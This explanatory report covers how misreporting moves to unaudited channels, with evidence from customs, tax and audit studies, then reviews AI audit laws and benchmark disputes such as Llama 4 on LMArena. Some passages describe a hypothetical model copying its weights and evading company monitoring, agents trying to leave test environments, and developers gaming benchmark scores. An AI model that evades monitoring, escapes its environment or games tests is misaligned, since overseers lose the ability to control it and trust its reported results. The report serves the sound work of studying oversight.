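### Small shipments and export zones in the Philippines

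Around 1990 the Philippine government paid private firms to inspect imports before they left the country of origin. The inspectors confirmed each shipment's value and tariff category, and Philippine customs officials still collected the duty. The programme covered only nine Asian origins, including Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong. It also exempted shipments declared at less than $5,000, so some importers split large shipments or understated their value.

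The government lowered the exemption to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November, both times without warning. This removed most of the benefit of small shipments, but importers could instead use the Philippines' export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could bring in materials without duty or inspection. An importer could set up in a zone, or find a firm already there, and then divert the goods into the domestic market. Getting into a zone was expensive, but each further shipment cost little, and enforcement can backfire when an alternative has this combination of costs.

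Yang compared imports from the nine inspected origins with imports from everywhere else, where the change in the exemption made no difference.

| Share of import value | Inspected origins, before | Inspected origins, after | Other origins, before | Other origins, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments worth $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

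In his main estimates, the reform cut small shipments by 1.7% of the value of imports from the inspected origins and raised shipments to the zones by 2.7%, a displacement ratio of about 1.6. Combined use of all the avoidance methods he could observe rose by 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so he found no detectable fall in total avoidance. The estimate is consistent with a fall of about 1.5 points as well as a large rise, so it does not establish that the reform made avoidance worse.

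All nine inspected origins were in Asia, so a surge of Asian investment in the zones could have produced a similar increase. Two findings count against this explanation. Imports from the nine origins had not moved differently from other imports in the 18 months before the reform, and the shift into the zones was larger for high-tariff goods, which an investment surge would not obviously favour. Some of the shift may still have been legal, with manufacturers moving into a zone and then importing their materials duty-free. The government would lose revenue from such moves, but nobody would have filed a false report.

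The reform seems to have lost the government money. Yang estimates that the government gained $21.9 million in duties on small shipments but lost $33.3 million in duties on goods that went through the zones. It also paid $28.0 million for the extra inspections, and after small savings on fees the net loss was $36.8 million.

Inspecting imports can still be worthwhile. Yang's *Integrity for Hire* (2008) finds that developing countries that hired inspectors between 1985 and 2000 saw their revenue from import duties rise by 15% to 30% in the first five years. The gain was 2.6 times the cost of the inspections. These countries chose when to start, so other reforms might explain some of the rise. But their other tax revenues hardly changed, and the result held within periods when the national leader, finance minister and head of customs all stayed the same.

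Yang attributes the difference to coverage. The Philippine programme covered less than half of imports at the time, whereas programmes in other countries that reported the figure usually covered 80% to 90%, so importers in most countries had few ways to avoid inspection. This explanation was made after the fact and relies on a single partial programme, but it fits the model well.

### Offsetting a corrected figure in Ecuador

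Company tax depends on profit, which is revenue minus costs. A tax office can check a firm's revenue against what its customers say they paid. It is much harder to check whether the firm really spent what it claims on consultants. If the tax office forces the firm to report another $100,000 of revenue, the firm can report another $100,000 of costs and pay the same tax as before.

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies what happened when Ecuador's tax office began to check revenue in this way. In 2011 and 2012 the office sent almost 8,000 notices to firms whose reported revenue was lower than the total from customers' purchase records, card sales, exports and bank interest. The notices asked the firms to correct returns they had already filed. The business year was over, so any change could only be in reporting.

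Most firms did nothing, and between 11% and 19% filed a corrected return, depending on the round. Some notices never arrived. Firms also had little to fear from ignoring them, because under Ecuador's law the tax office could prosecute a firm for failing to respond only if it had delivered the notice by hand, and it sent these by email to save money.

The firms that raised their reported revenue seem to have admitted roughly what they thought the tax office could prove. In the first round, the notice said only that there was a gap, and firms raised their reported revenue by 36 cents for every dollar of the gap. In the two later rounds, the notice stated the tax office's own figure, and firms raised their reported revenue by 93 cents per dollar. More than a third of the firms that filed corrections in those rounds matched the figure exactly.

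The firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. The researchers reproduce a sample notice to a firm that had declared $190,500 in revenue when the tax office had found $255,300. Ecuadorian firms pass 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so a profitable firm that added the missing $64,800 and left its costs alone would owe another $13,770 in tax. If it also raised its costs by 96 cents per dollar, it would owe only about $550 more.

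Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the notices brought in about $2 million. If every firm in the two later rounds had matched the tax office's figure without changing anything else, the government would have collected $193 million. Most of that difference comes from firms that ignored the notice, but the firms that filed corrections would also have paid around $23 million more if they hadn't offset the added revenue.

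Honest mistakes probably don't explain most of this. Over a quarter of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all, and more than half of the gaps exceeded $50,000. Firms making honest mistakes would also have to have forgotten revenue and costs in almost equal amounts. The costs they added tended to be hard to verify, such as legal and consulting services, and they increased "Other Administrative Costs" more often than any other line.

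But some of the added costs were probably real. In 26% of company returns for 2009 and 2010, firms had reported lower costs than their suppliers' records implied. Ecuador's tax office considers profit as a share of revenue when it chooses whom to audit, so a firm can attract less attention by hiding revenue and genuine costs together. The 96 cents is therefore not exactly a displacement ratio of 0.96, because some firms may have been correcting both their revenue and their costs. The study does show that correcting revenue, the figure that was checked, had almost no effect on taxable profit.

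An AI developer's judgment that a model is safe to release similarly depends on both how dangerous the model's abilities are and how well the safeguards contain them. Suppose an auditor checks the ability tests and finds that the model is better at helping with a cyberattack than the developer had said. The developer could accept the correction, raise its estimate of how many attacks its filters block from 90% to 98%, and still conclude that the model is safe to release. An auditor who checked only the ability tests could not detect the change. The idea that a developer might do this is an inference from tax reporting, and this report has no evidence that any developer has done it.

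### Displacement without dishonesty

Both Yang and Carrillo and colleagues connect their results to an older theory about pay. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and know that workers would respond to a bonus. It argues that most workers have several tasks, and that a bonus for one draws effort away from the others, a loss the employer may not be able to measure. The usual illustration is a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores and stops teaching anything that isn't on the test. If two tasks compete for the same hours and the employer can measure only one, it may be best to pay no bonus at all.

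An audit affects a safety team's effort much as a bonus does. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a month writing up test results and 50 hours keeping the incident log. Its company learns that an auditor will check every test result, so the team starts to spend 80 hours on the test results and only 20 on the incident log. The log soon has missing entries and wrong dates. Misreporting has moved from the audited channel to the unaudited one, even though nobody has lied or decided to hide anything.

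The remedy is also different, because higher penalties would probably make this problem worse by giving the team even more reason to concentrate on the test results. The company would do better to hire another person to keep the log. The theory assumes that the number of hours is fixed, but a rich developer that takes an audit seriously can hire more staff, so this kind of displacement may be temporary.

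### Audits and relatives on Indonesian roads

The best experimental evidence on displacement comes from 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a government-funded road. Before construction began, Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, told a randomly chosen group of the villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

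To measure theft without relying on village officials or auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from each finished road and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. Others surveyed local suppliers about prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. He compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent. He built test roads to find out how much material is normally lost during honest construction.

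In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The 8.5-point difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and it shrinks to 4.8 points when Olken compares villages only within the groups he used for randomisation. When he includes the small additional works that accompanied the roads, the estimated difference is about 9 points by either method and the evidence is stronger.

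The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but didn't check whether the workers were related to the people in charge. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head became 14 points more likely. These are large increases, given that about 30% of surveyed households had someone working on the project.

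Olken thinks hiring relatives may have been a substitute for theft, though he calls the evidence suggestive and "by no means definitive". An official worried about the audit might instead have hired relatives because he trusted them to do good work. If so, one might expect him to hire more people with many social ties as well, and Olken found no clear sign of that. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

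We can't calculate a displacement ratio here, because the fall is measured in money and the rise is measured in jobs. I'd guess the ratio is low in terms of cost to the village, because unskilled labour made up only about a fifth of spending on the roads and the relatives presumably did at least some of the work.

Audits may also change how closely other people watch. In some villages, also chosen at random, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to explain their spending, some with an anonymous comment form. On average, the invitations and forms made little difference to missing spending.

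*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a working paper that reanalyses Olken's data, found that the effect of the invitations and forms differed greatly between audited and unaudited villages. It focused on villages where schools had handed out the invitations, because village heads tended to give invitations to their own supporters. The invitations and forms cut missing spending by 8.3 percentage points where no audit was coming, but had almost no effect where one was. Missing spending averaged 30.3% in villages with neither kind of monitoring, 19.2% with only an audit, 21.2% with only the school invitations and 20.1% with both.

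The villagers' behaviour at the meetings is consistent with this. In villages without an audit, the invitations and forms led villagers to raise more problems and made meetings more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. In audited villages, neither effect was detectable. The invitations also raised attendance less in audited villages, but that difference could be due to chance. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that villagers saw less point in speaking up when professionals were going to check the project anyway.

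A less worrying explanation is that officials in audited villages were already stealing less, so villagers had less to complain about. The reanalysis also splits the villages into fairly small groups that were not the focus of the original experiment. I would treat the result as a plausible warning rather than an established effect.

If the warning is right, it matters for AI, where much of what the public knows comes from journalists, independent researchers and employees. If they scrutinized a developer less because it had passed an audit of its test results, misreports about its in-house use of AI would be less likely to be discovered. The developer would then have more reason to make such misreports, and anyone trying to measure displacement would find fewer of them.

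### Company earnings after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Managers who want to report higher profits can change the accounts, which is called accrual-based earnings management, or change the business, which is called real earnings management. A company that is owed $500 million might change its accounts by assuming that 2% of that money will go unpaid instead of 3%, which adds $5 million to this year's profit. It might get the same $5 million by postponing a research project until January. An auditor can challenge the estimate of unpaid debts, but she can't easily object to the postponed research, because a sensible manager might have postponed it anyway.

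The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made accrual-based earnings management riskier by tightening the supervision of auditors. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2004) found that accrual-based management rose steadily from 1987 until the law passed, then fell significantly. Real earnings management had been declining before the law and rose significantly after it. The paper concludes that companies switched from accrual-based to real earnings management.

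*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* presents contrary evidence that real earnings management fell after the new rules, in both the short and long run. Accrual-based management also fell at first but later returned to its old level. On this evidence, companies did not switch from accrual-based to real earnings management, and the improvement in their accounts was temporary.

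It is hard to say who is right. The law came soon after Enron and other scandals, which could have changed managers' behaviour by themselves, and comparing the years before and after can't easily separate the two effects. Researchers also have to estimate how much a company would normally have spent on research or advertising, and different estimates can produce different trends. This evidence is much weaker than that from customs or tax, where one group faced the new check and another didn't, or where researchers could compare two versions of the same tax return.

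Real earnings management is still a useful comparison because it involves no false statement. The company actually spends less on research and reports that accurately in its accounts. A developer could respond similarly to an audit of its test results by training the model on questions that closely resemble the audited test. The reported score would be accurate, and a backcheck with the same questions would confirm it, but the score would be less informative about how the model behaves elsewhere. An audit that checks only for false reports would miss this.

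### How common displacement is

Large displacement may be the exception. Yang notes that earlier studies of law enforcement typically found little or no displacement. For example, DiNardo and Lemieux found that when American states raised the drinking age, consumption shifted only slightly from alcohol to marijuana.

Olken's experiment had a similar result. Invitations to village meetings cut missing spending on labour by 14 to 22 percentage points, probably because workers came to the meetings and defended their wages. Missing spending on materials hardly changed, although officials could have made up the loss by stealing more rock and gravel, which villagers had less personal reason to protect.

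Researchers may underestimate displacement. According to Yang, most earlier studies treated it as a side issue, so they may have missed some of it. Yang thinks his own estimate is too low because he could observe only three ways of avoiding duty. But the published literature could also overstate displacement, because a dramatic case of enforcement backfiring is more interesting to read about, and perhaps easier to publish, than another case where misreporting didn't move.

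An audit can also reduce misreporting in places it doesn't cover. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because he worried that officials in a neighbouring village would hear that auditors were coming and behave better too. Similarly, a developer might report incidents more accurately if an auditor checking test results could come across the incident log. The displacement ratio would then be negative.

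### When to expect displacement

High stakes make switching more likely because they justify the cost of setting up a new way to misreport. In the Philippines, for a product group with a typical volume of imports, a tariff 10 percentage points higher was associated with an additional shift into the export zones equal to 1.6% of imports. In a related finding, Cohen and colleagues report that accrual-based earnings management rose before 2002, at the same time as companies were paying managers more in shares and options. For an AI developer, the stakes are probably highest just before a major release or when a model is close to a compute threshold.

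Stakes seem to matter much less for offsetting than for switching. Firms in Ecuador raised their reported costs by a similar amount per dollar of revenue gap, whether the gap was small or large, probably because entering a larger number on another line takes little effort. A developer could therefore offset a correction that is too minor to justify switching.

The alternative also has to be easy to use. "Other Administrative Costs" was easy to use because nobody could verify it without a full audit, and the export zones were easy to use after the first shipment. Loose wording is probably the easiest alternative for a developer. A phrase such as "limited internal use" requires no forged records and would be difficult to prove false. Developers can also afford alternatives that require some setup. Yang expects displacement to expensive methods to be greatest among organised groups, because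 they are less short of cash, and the same reasoning applies to a large company with many lawyers and engineers.

Misreporting is most likely to move when the auditor checks only one of several items that lead to the same result. Importers could use either small shipments or export zones to avoid the same duty, and revenue and costs both determined the same tax. An audit of a developer's test results would therefore be more likely to push misreporting into claims about safeguards and in-house use, which affect the same judgment about risk, than into the figure for training compute, which mostly determines whether a law applies. If the auditor checked all three of the items that affect the risk judgment, the developer would be closer to the position of an importer in a country that inspects 90% of its imports.

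## What current laws and agreements let auditors examine

When misreporting moves, it tends to move to reports that nobody checks, so an audit's scope can matter as much as its rigour. As of December 2026, none of the main laws on advanced AI yet requires developers to be audited. Illinois will be the first state to require an audit, from January 2028. Until then, auditors can examine only what developers agree to show them.

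### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law to follow the same template, after California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three make developers publish or file reports about themselves, and the Illinois law adds a yearly third-party audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, so the first audit reports may not appear until well into 2028.

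Only a "large frontier developer" needs an auditor, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. This version predates the governor's signature, so some details of the final law may differ. DLA Piper (2026) also describes the signed law as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks.

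Section 10 covers more than its title suggests. It requires a large developer to:

- publish a safety framework that addresses ten topics, including risks from in-house use, and then follow it
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
- send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use
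- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how well it follows its own framework.

An auditor who takes the last duty seriously has to check whether the developer's published test results are true, at least where an error would be material. She can also check whether the developer did things when it promised to. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to test a new model for dangerous biological abilities before staff use it extensively. If the logs show that extensive use began three weeks before the test, she should report the deviation and the company's explanation. She also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

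The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most direct conflicts of interest, but an auditor could still lose next year's contract over a harsh report, which was the problem in Gujarat. The text doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client or provide for backchecks.

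The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the law. But the developer may require her to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are a reasonable precaution against theft, though they would make it harder to check later whether her report matched what she read.

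The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can request access to the report, but again "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that officials may sometimes obtain one, but the text doesn't explain how. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy permits. It could still redact the most damaging paragraph on security grounds, and the regulator might have no easy way to tell whether those grounds were valid.

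A false statement can cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If a false statement saved a company $20 million by avoiding a delayed launch, as in the earlier example, even a guaranteed $1 million fine wouldn't deter it. Most of the deterrence would have to come from lost customers, other lawsuits and embarrassment.

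These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The same text also forbids smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for them or for auditors who file false reports.

### Reports without a required audit

California's SB 53 requires nearly the same reports as the Illinois law, from the same kind of company, but no audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes this approach, in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can then verify the claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so the state currently relies much more on trusting developers' disclosures than on verifying them.

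The public can read the frameworks and release reports. The state receives incident reports and summaries of risk from in-house use, and the California Legislature exempted both from public-records requests. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for a false statement.

In September 2026 California also passed two laws about auditors. One, AB 1405, creates a public registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in the state must be registered from 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't take a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General.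 According to Mondaq, auditors must also describe the audit's limitations in their report and keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. These records could make a later backcheck possible, although the law doesn't require one.

The second law, SB 813, creates a more select group of auditors called independent verification organisations, which the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept payment from the company they assess, at reasonable market rates and without conditions on the result. The state must develop procedures for suspending or removing them, and must consider material misrepresentations in their audit reports as one of the grounds. The organisations file a yearly report with the state about their methods and funding, but not about what they found at each company.

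Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 does offer a modest incentive, because a developer sued over harm from its AI can point to an audit, which the court would treat as relevant but not conclusive. The incentive rewards a company for having had an audit, even if it doesn't publish the findings. It might also make lenient auditors more attractive, since a critical audit could help the plaintiff.

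In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Governor of California brought forward two of these laws' deadlines, to 1 May 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry. The Governor also asked state officials to study whether verifiers should work inside large developers' offices and check the developers' frameworks, release reports and risk assessments.

New York's RAISE Act, which is modeled on California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither state has an equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act, her office said the maximum penalty for a false statement was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

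The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Cooley (2026) classes parts of the act, along with the California and New York laws, as rules that mostly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act. The code asks them to send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model and, in many cases, to have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

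An outside evaluation of this kind tests the model and doesn't have to check the company's records. The AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents, request access to the model, including its source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can use these powers when it sees a reason to investigate, but the act doesn't require a yearly audit of a developer's reports.

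Fines are much higher in Europe, where a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times the most Illinois could impose for a first violation. Detection may be less likely without a regular audit, but even a one-in-twenty chance of a fine that size would mean an expected penalty of €30 million, which could deter the company.

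### Pledges and proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Each company sets up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
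3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company responds.

The third layer is an audit of controls. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring software detects agents that try to leave their test environment without comparing the software's alerts with the company's public account of escapes. The accord lets each company choose its auditor. It contains no standards for independence, no duty to publish the findings and no penalties.

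Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by pledging to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to give METR, could examine in-house use and governance records that no law yet opens to auditors. But each company chooses its evaluators and agrees on the terms of their work with them, and those terms can be restrictive. OpenAI, for example, controls whom Apollo Research may interview.

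No statute punishes a company for abandoning its pledge. But a company that lied publicly about what its evaluators found could violate SB 53's ban on false statements, if the lie concerned catastrophic risk or how the company manages that risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, whereas the Illinois auditor checks only whether the developer follows its framework. The bill has not become law, so it doesn't give anyone access yet.

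The largest change since October is in California, where officials have proposed making independent checks mandatory. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards and for independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and consider assigning their work instead of letting AI companies hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings.

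If California adopted all of this, it would fix two of the main weaknesses of the Illinois audit, because developers could no longer choose their auditor or edit what the regulator reads. Developers would apparently still pay for their audits, since CalMatters mentions a surcharge on their fees to auditors. The proposals all need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but the legislature could weaken or drop the proposals.

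Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia's legislators have only ordered a study of how the state might license auditors.

### Which reports the rules cover

The table covers enacted laws and the signed accord. "Audited" means an outside auditor must examine at least part of that channel. The table omits the FRONTIER Act because it is only a bill, and the embedded-evaluator pledges because their scope varies by agreement.

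| Instrument | Evaluation results | Public releases | Internal deployment | Training compute | Governance records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Audited | Audited | Audited, mainly risk assessments | Not covered | Framework and controls audited; incident reports reported but not audited |
| California SB 53 | Reported but not audited | Reported but not audited | Reported but not audited | Not covered | Reported but not audited |
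| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Reported but not audited | Reported but not audited | Reported but not audited | Not covered | Reported but not audited |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Reported but not audited; outsiders test some models | Reported but not audited | Reported but not audited | Reported but not audited | Reported but not audited |
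| White House Accord (voluntary) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Controls audited |

The Illinois audit could improve reports outside Illinois. A developer usually publishes one framework and one system card for each model, so a false figure that an auditor finds in the Illinois audit would also be in the documents people read in California and Europe.

Training compute has the weakest coverage. The three state laws use it to decide which companies have duties, but none requires an outsider to check the total. In Illinois, a developer that calculates its training run as 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations when the true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁶ may not qualify as a frontier developer, and so would have no auditor who could find the mistake. This probably matters more for newcomers close to the threshold than for the largest developers, which would have trouble claiming to be under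 it.

Incident reports are a more serious gap because they concern the largest developers too. Illinois requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. This duty is in Section 15, but the audit covers only Section 10. The framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor can check whether the developer has a sensible procedure and follows it. But the auditor doesn't have to confirm that the developer reported every incident or described each one truthfully.

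Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server and nobody is hurt. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company might still have to report the event if the model used deceptive techniques to evade the company's monitoring in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. An engineer who logs the event as "unexpected file transfer" instead of "attempt to evade monitoring" could affect whether it is reported to the state. If audits make it harder to misstate test results, misreporting could easily move to the wording of these logs.

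The omission of incident reporting from the Illinois audit requirement may be a drafting oversight. Another section of the text lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires audits of both their risk assessments and their incident reporting. It would be odd for legislators to set that condition and deliberately leave incident reporting out of the state's own audits.

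The Illinois auditor can check whether a company assessed the risks of using its models internally and followed its framework. But the developer doesn't have to report how much of its research the model does, so the auditor may have no figure to verify. The law also lets the developer propose a different "reasonable schedule" for sending the state its risk summaries, which are otherwise due every three months.

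Even where the table has "audited", the standard can be weak because the developer writes the framework. Consider two companies:

- The first promises 200 hours of attacks on its safeguards before each release. It manages 150 hours, so the auditor reports a deviation and the company may have to pay a fine.
- The second promises "appropriate testing", does 20 hours and passes.

This kind of audit gives the first company a good reason to rewrite its promise. The law requires the company to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so the change would be visible, but the law sets no minimum number of hours that would prevent it.

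Illinois directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these offer limited help. The Transparency Coalition notes that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, and is voluntary. California's proposal for state baseline standards and the FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy would both make vague promises less advantageous to developers.

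### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same scope can justify very different amounts of confidence. An auditor who spends an afternoon reading a summary and one who spends six months with the original logs could both write that a company's test results were accurate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed their four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to show this difference. The levels rise as the auditor gets more access to non-public information, has more time, and has to rely less on the company's word.

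The examples of deception in the table are illustrations and not part of the group's definitions.

| Level | Access and methods | Deception the auditor could plausibly detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, with limited non-public access | A published score that doesn't match the test logs |
| 2 | Wider access and a look at the company as a whole, with less reliance on its own statements | Two bad test results that the company left out of its system card but that staff discussed in internal messages |
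| 3 | Deeper access than at level 2, and stronger checks of the company's evidence | A safety sign-off with a false date, exposed by a file history that the company didn't prepare for the audit |
| 4 | Continuous verification that can withstand active attempts to deceive the auditor | A coordinated effort to hide a training run, with false logs and coached staff |

At level 1, the auditor mostly has to assume that the company gave her the right material. If a developer ran eight tests and sent her logs for only six, she could check all six without suspecting that two were missing.

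Level 2 makes omissions riskier because more people and records can contradict the company's account. The developer would have to keep the two missing tests out of emails, meeting notes and interviews as well as the system card. At level 4, the auditor assumes the company may have altered all of these, so she needs evidence it doesn't control, such as independent measurements of its chips. Level 4 is meant to justify the confidence governments would want for a treaty.

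Brundage and Dreksler's group rated the best outside checks of early 2026 at about level 1. They recommended that level as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's embedded team at Anthropic may now be close to level 2, since it has broad access over a longer period. Its work is hard to place on the scale, though, because an audit also needs a stated standard, and embedded evaluators may pursue their own questions. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was deeper than an ordinary model test but fell well short of an assessment of the whole company.

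None of the laws requires an audit to reach a particular level. An Illinois auditor might comply with something close to level 1, because the law doesn't require her to run her own tests or interview anyone. A determined auditor could probably reach level 2 by using her right to all reasonably necessary materials and her duty to assess internal controls. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as a yearly compliance check, and a yearly check cannot provide the continuous verification of level 4.

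SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no audit, so they fall below the scale. SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for who may carry out an audit but not for how deep it must go. Outside evaluations under the EU's code are roughly equivalent to level 1, while an investigation by the AI Office could go deeper if it used all its powers. A company could satisfy the White House Accord at level 1 or below, because the accord sets no minimum for the auditor's access. California's November proposals come closest to requiring level 2 by law, because they call for continuing assessments and "sufficient" access to the models, but much would depend on how the legislature defined "sufficient."

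The levels describe an audit's depth, not how many reporting channels it covers. A developer could truthfully advertise a level 2 audit of its test results while its incident log went unaudited. In Yang's model, a strict check on one channel can leave more misreporting overall than a lenient one, so auditing only the test results at level 2 could leave more misreporting than auditing both channels at level 1.

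## Evaluation results and public releases: what outside checks have found

Illinois's auditors won't start work until 2028, so most of the people who have corrected developers' test results so far did not audit for a living. Some run leaderboards, some write benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and a few test models by agreement with the developer. Their results have occasionally differed from the ones the developer published. In several of these disputes, the developer had also released a different model to the public from the one that got the published score.

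### Two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. Its launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. On LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a rating much like a chess player's. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the experimental Maverick reached second place, but it was a variation optimised for conversation and people could not download it.

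LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons and adding the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder (2025) reports that in the published comparisons, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. The downloadable version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place, which is weak evidence for the exact rank.

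In Meta's partial defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (also quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

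Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. He was leaving to found his own company and harshly criticized Meta's AI operation, so he isn't a neutral witness. But his remark is the closest thing to evidence of intent in any of these cases. The votes and rankings could only show that the two versions behaved differently.

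LMArena then published an updated policy in September 2025. If a model collected votes before its release, LMArena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The policy also limits the leaderboard to generally available models, though LMArena says this rule was not new.

### Choosing the best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million LMArena votes and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had tested 10 over three months. Neither had to publish the scores of the versions it didn't release.

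Private testing inflates a published score even if every vote is honest. Each rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck, and the highest of several ratings will usually be one that benefited from it. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between the two copies.

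If those are 95% margins, each score has a standard deviation of about 10.7 points due to luck. The highest of 27 such scores is on average about 2 standard deviations above the true value, so a developer that submitted 27 identical models and published only the best score would gain about 21 points by luck.

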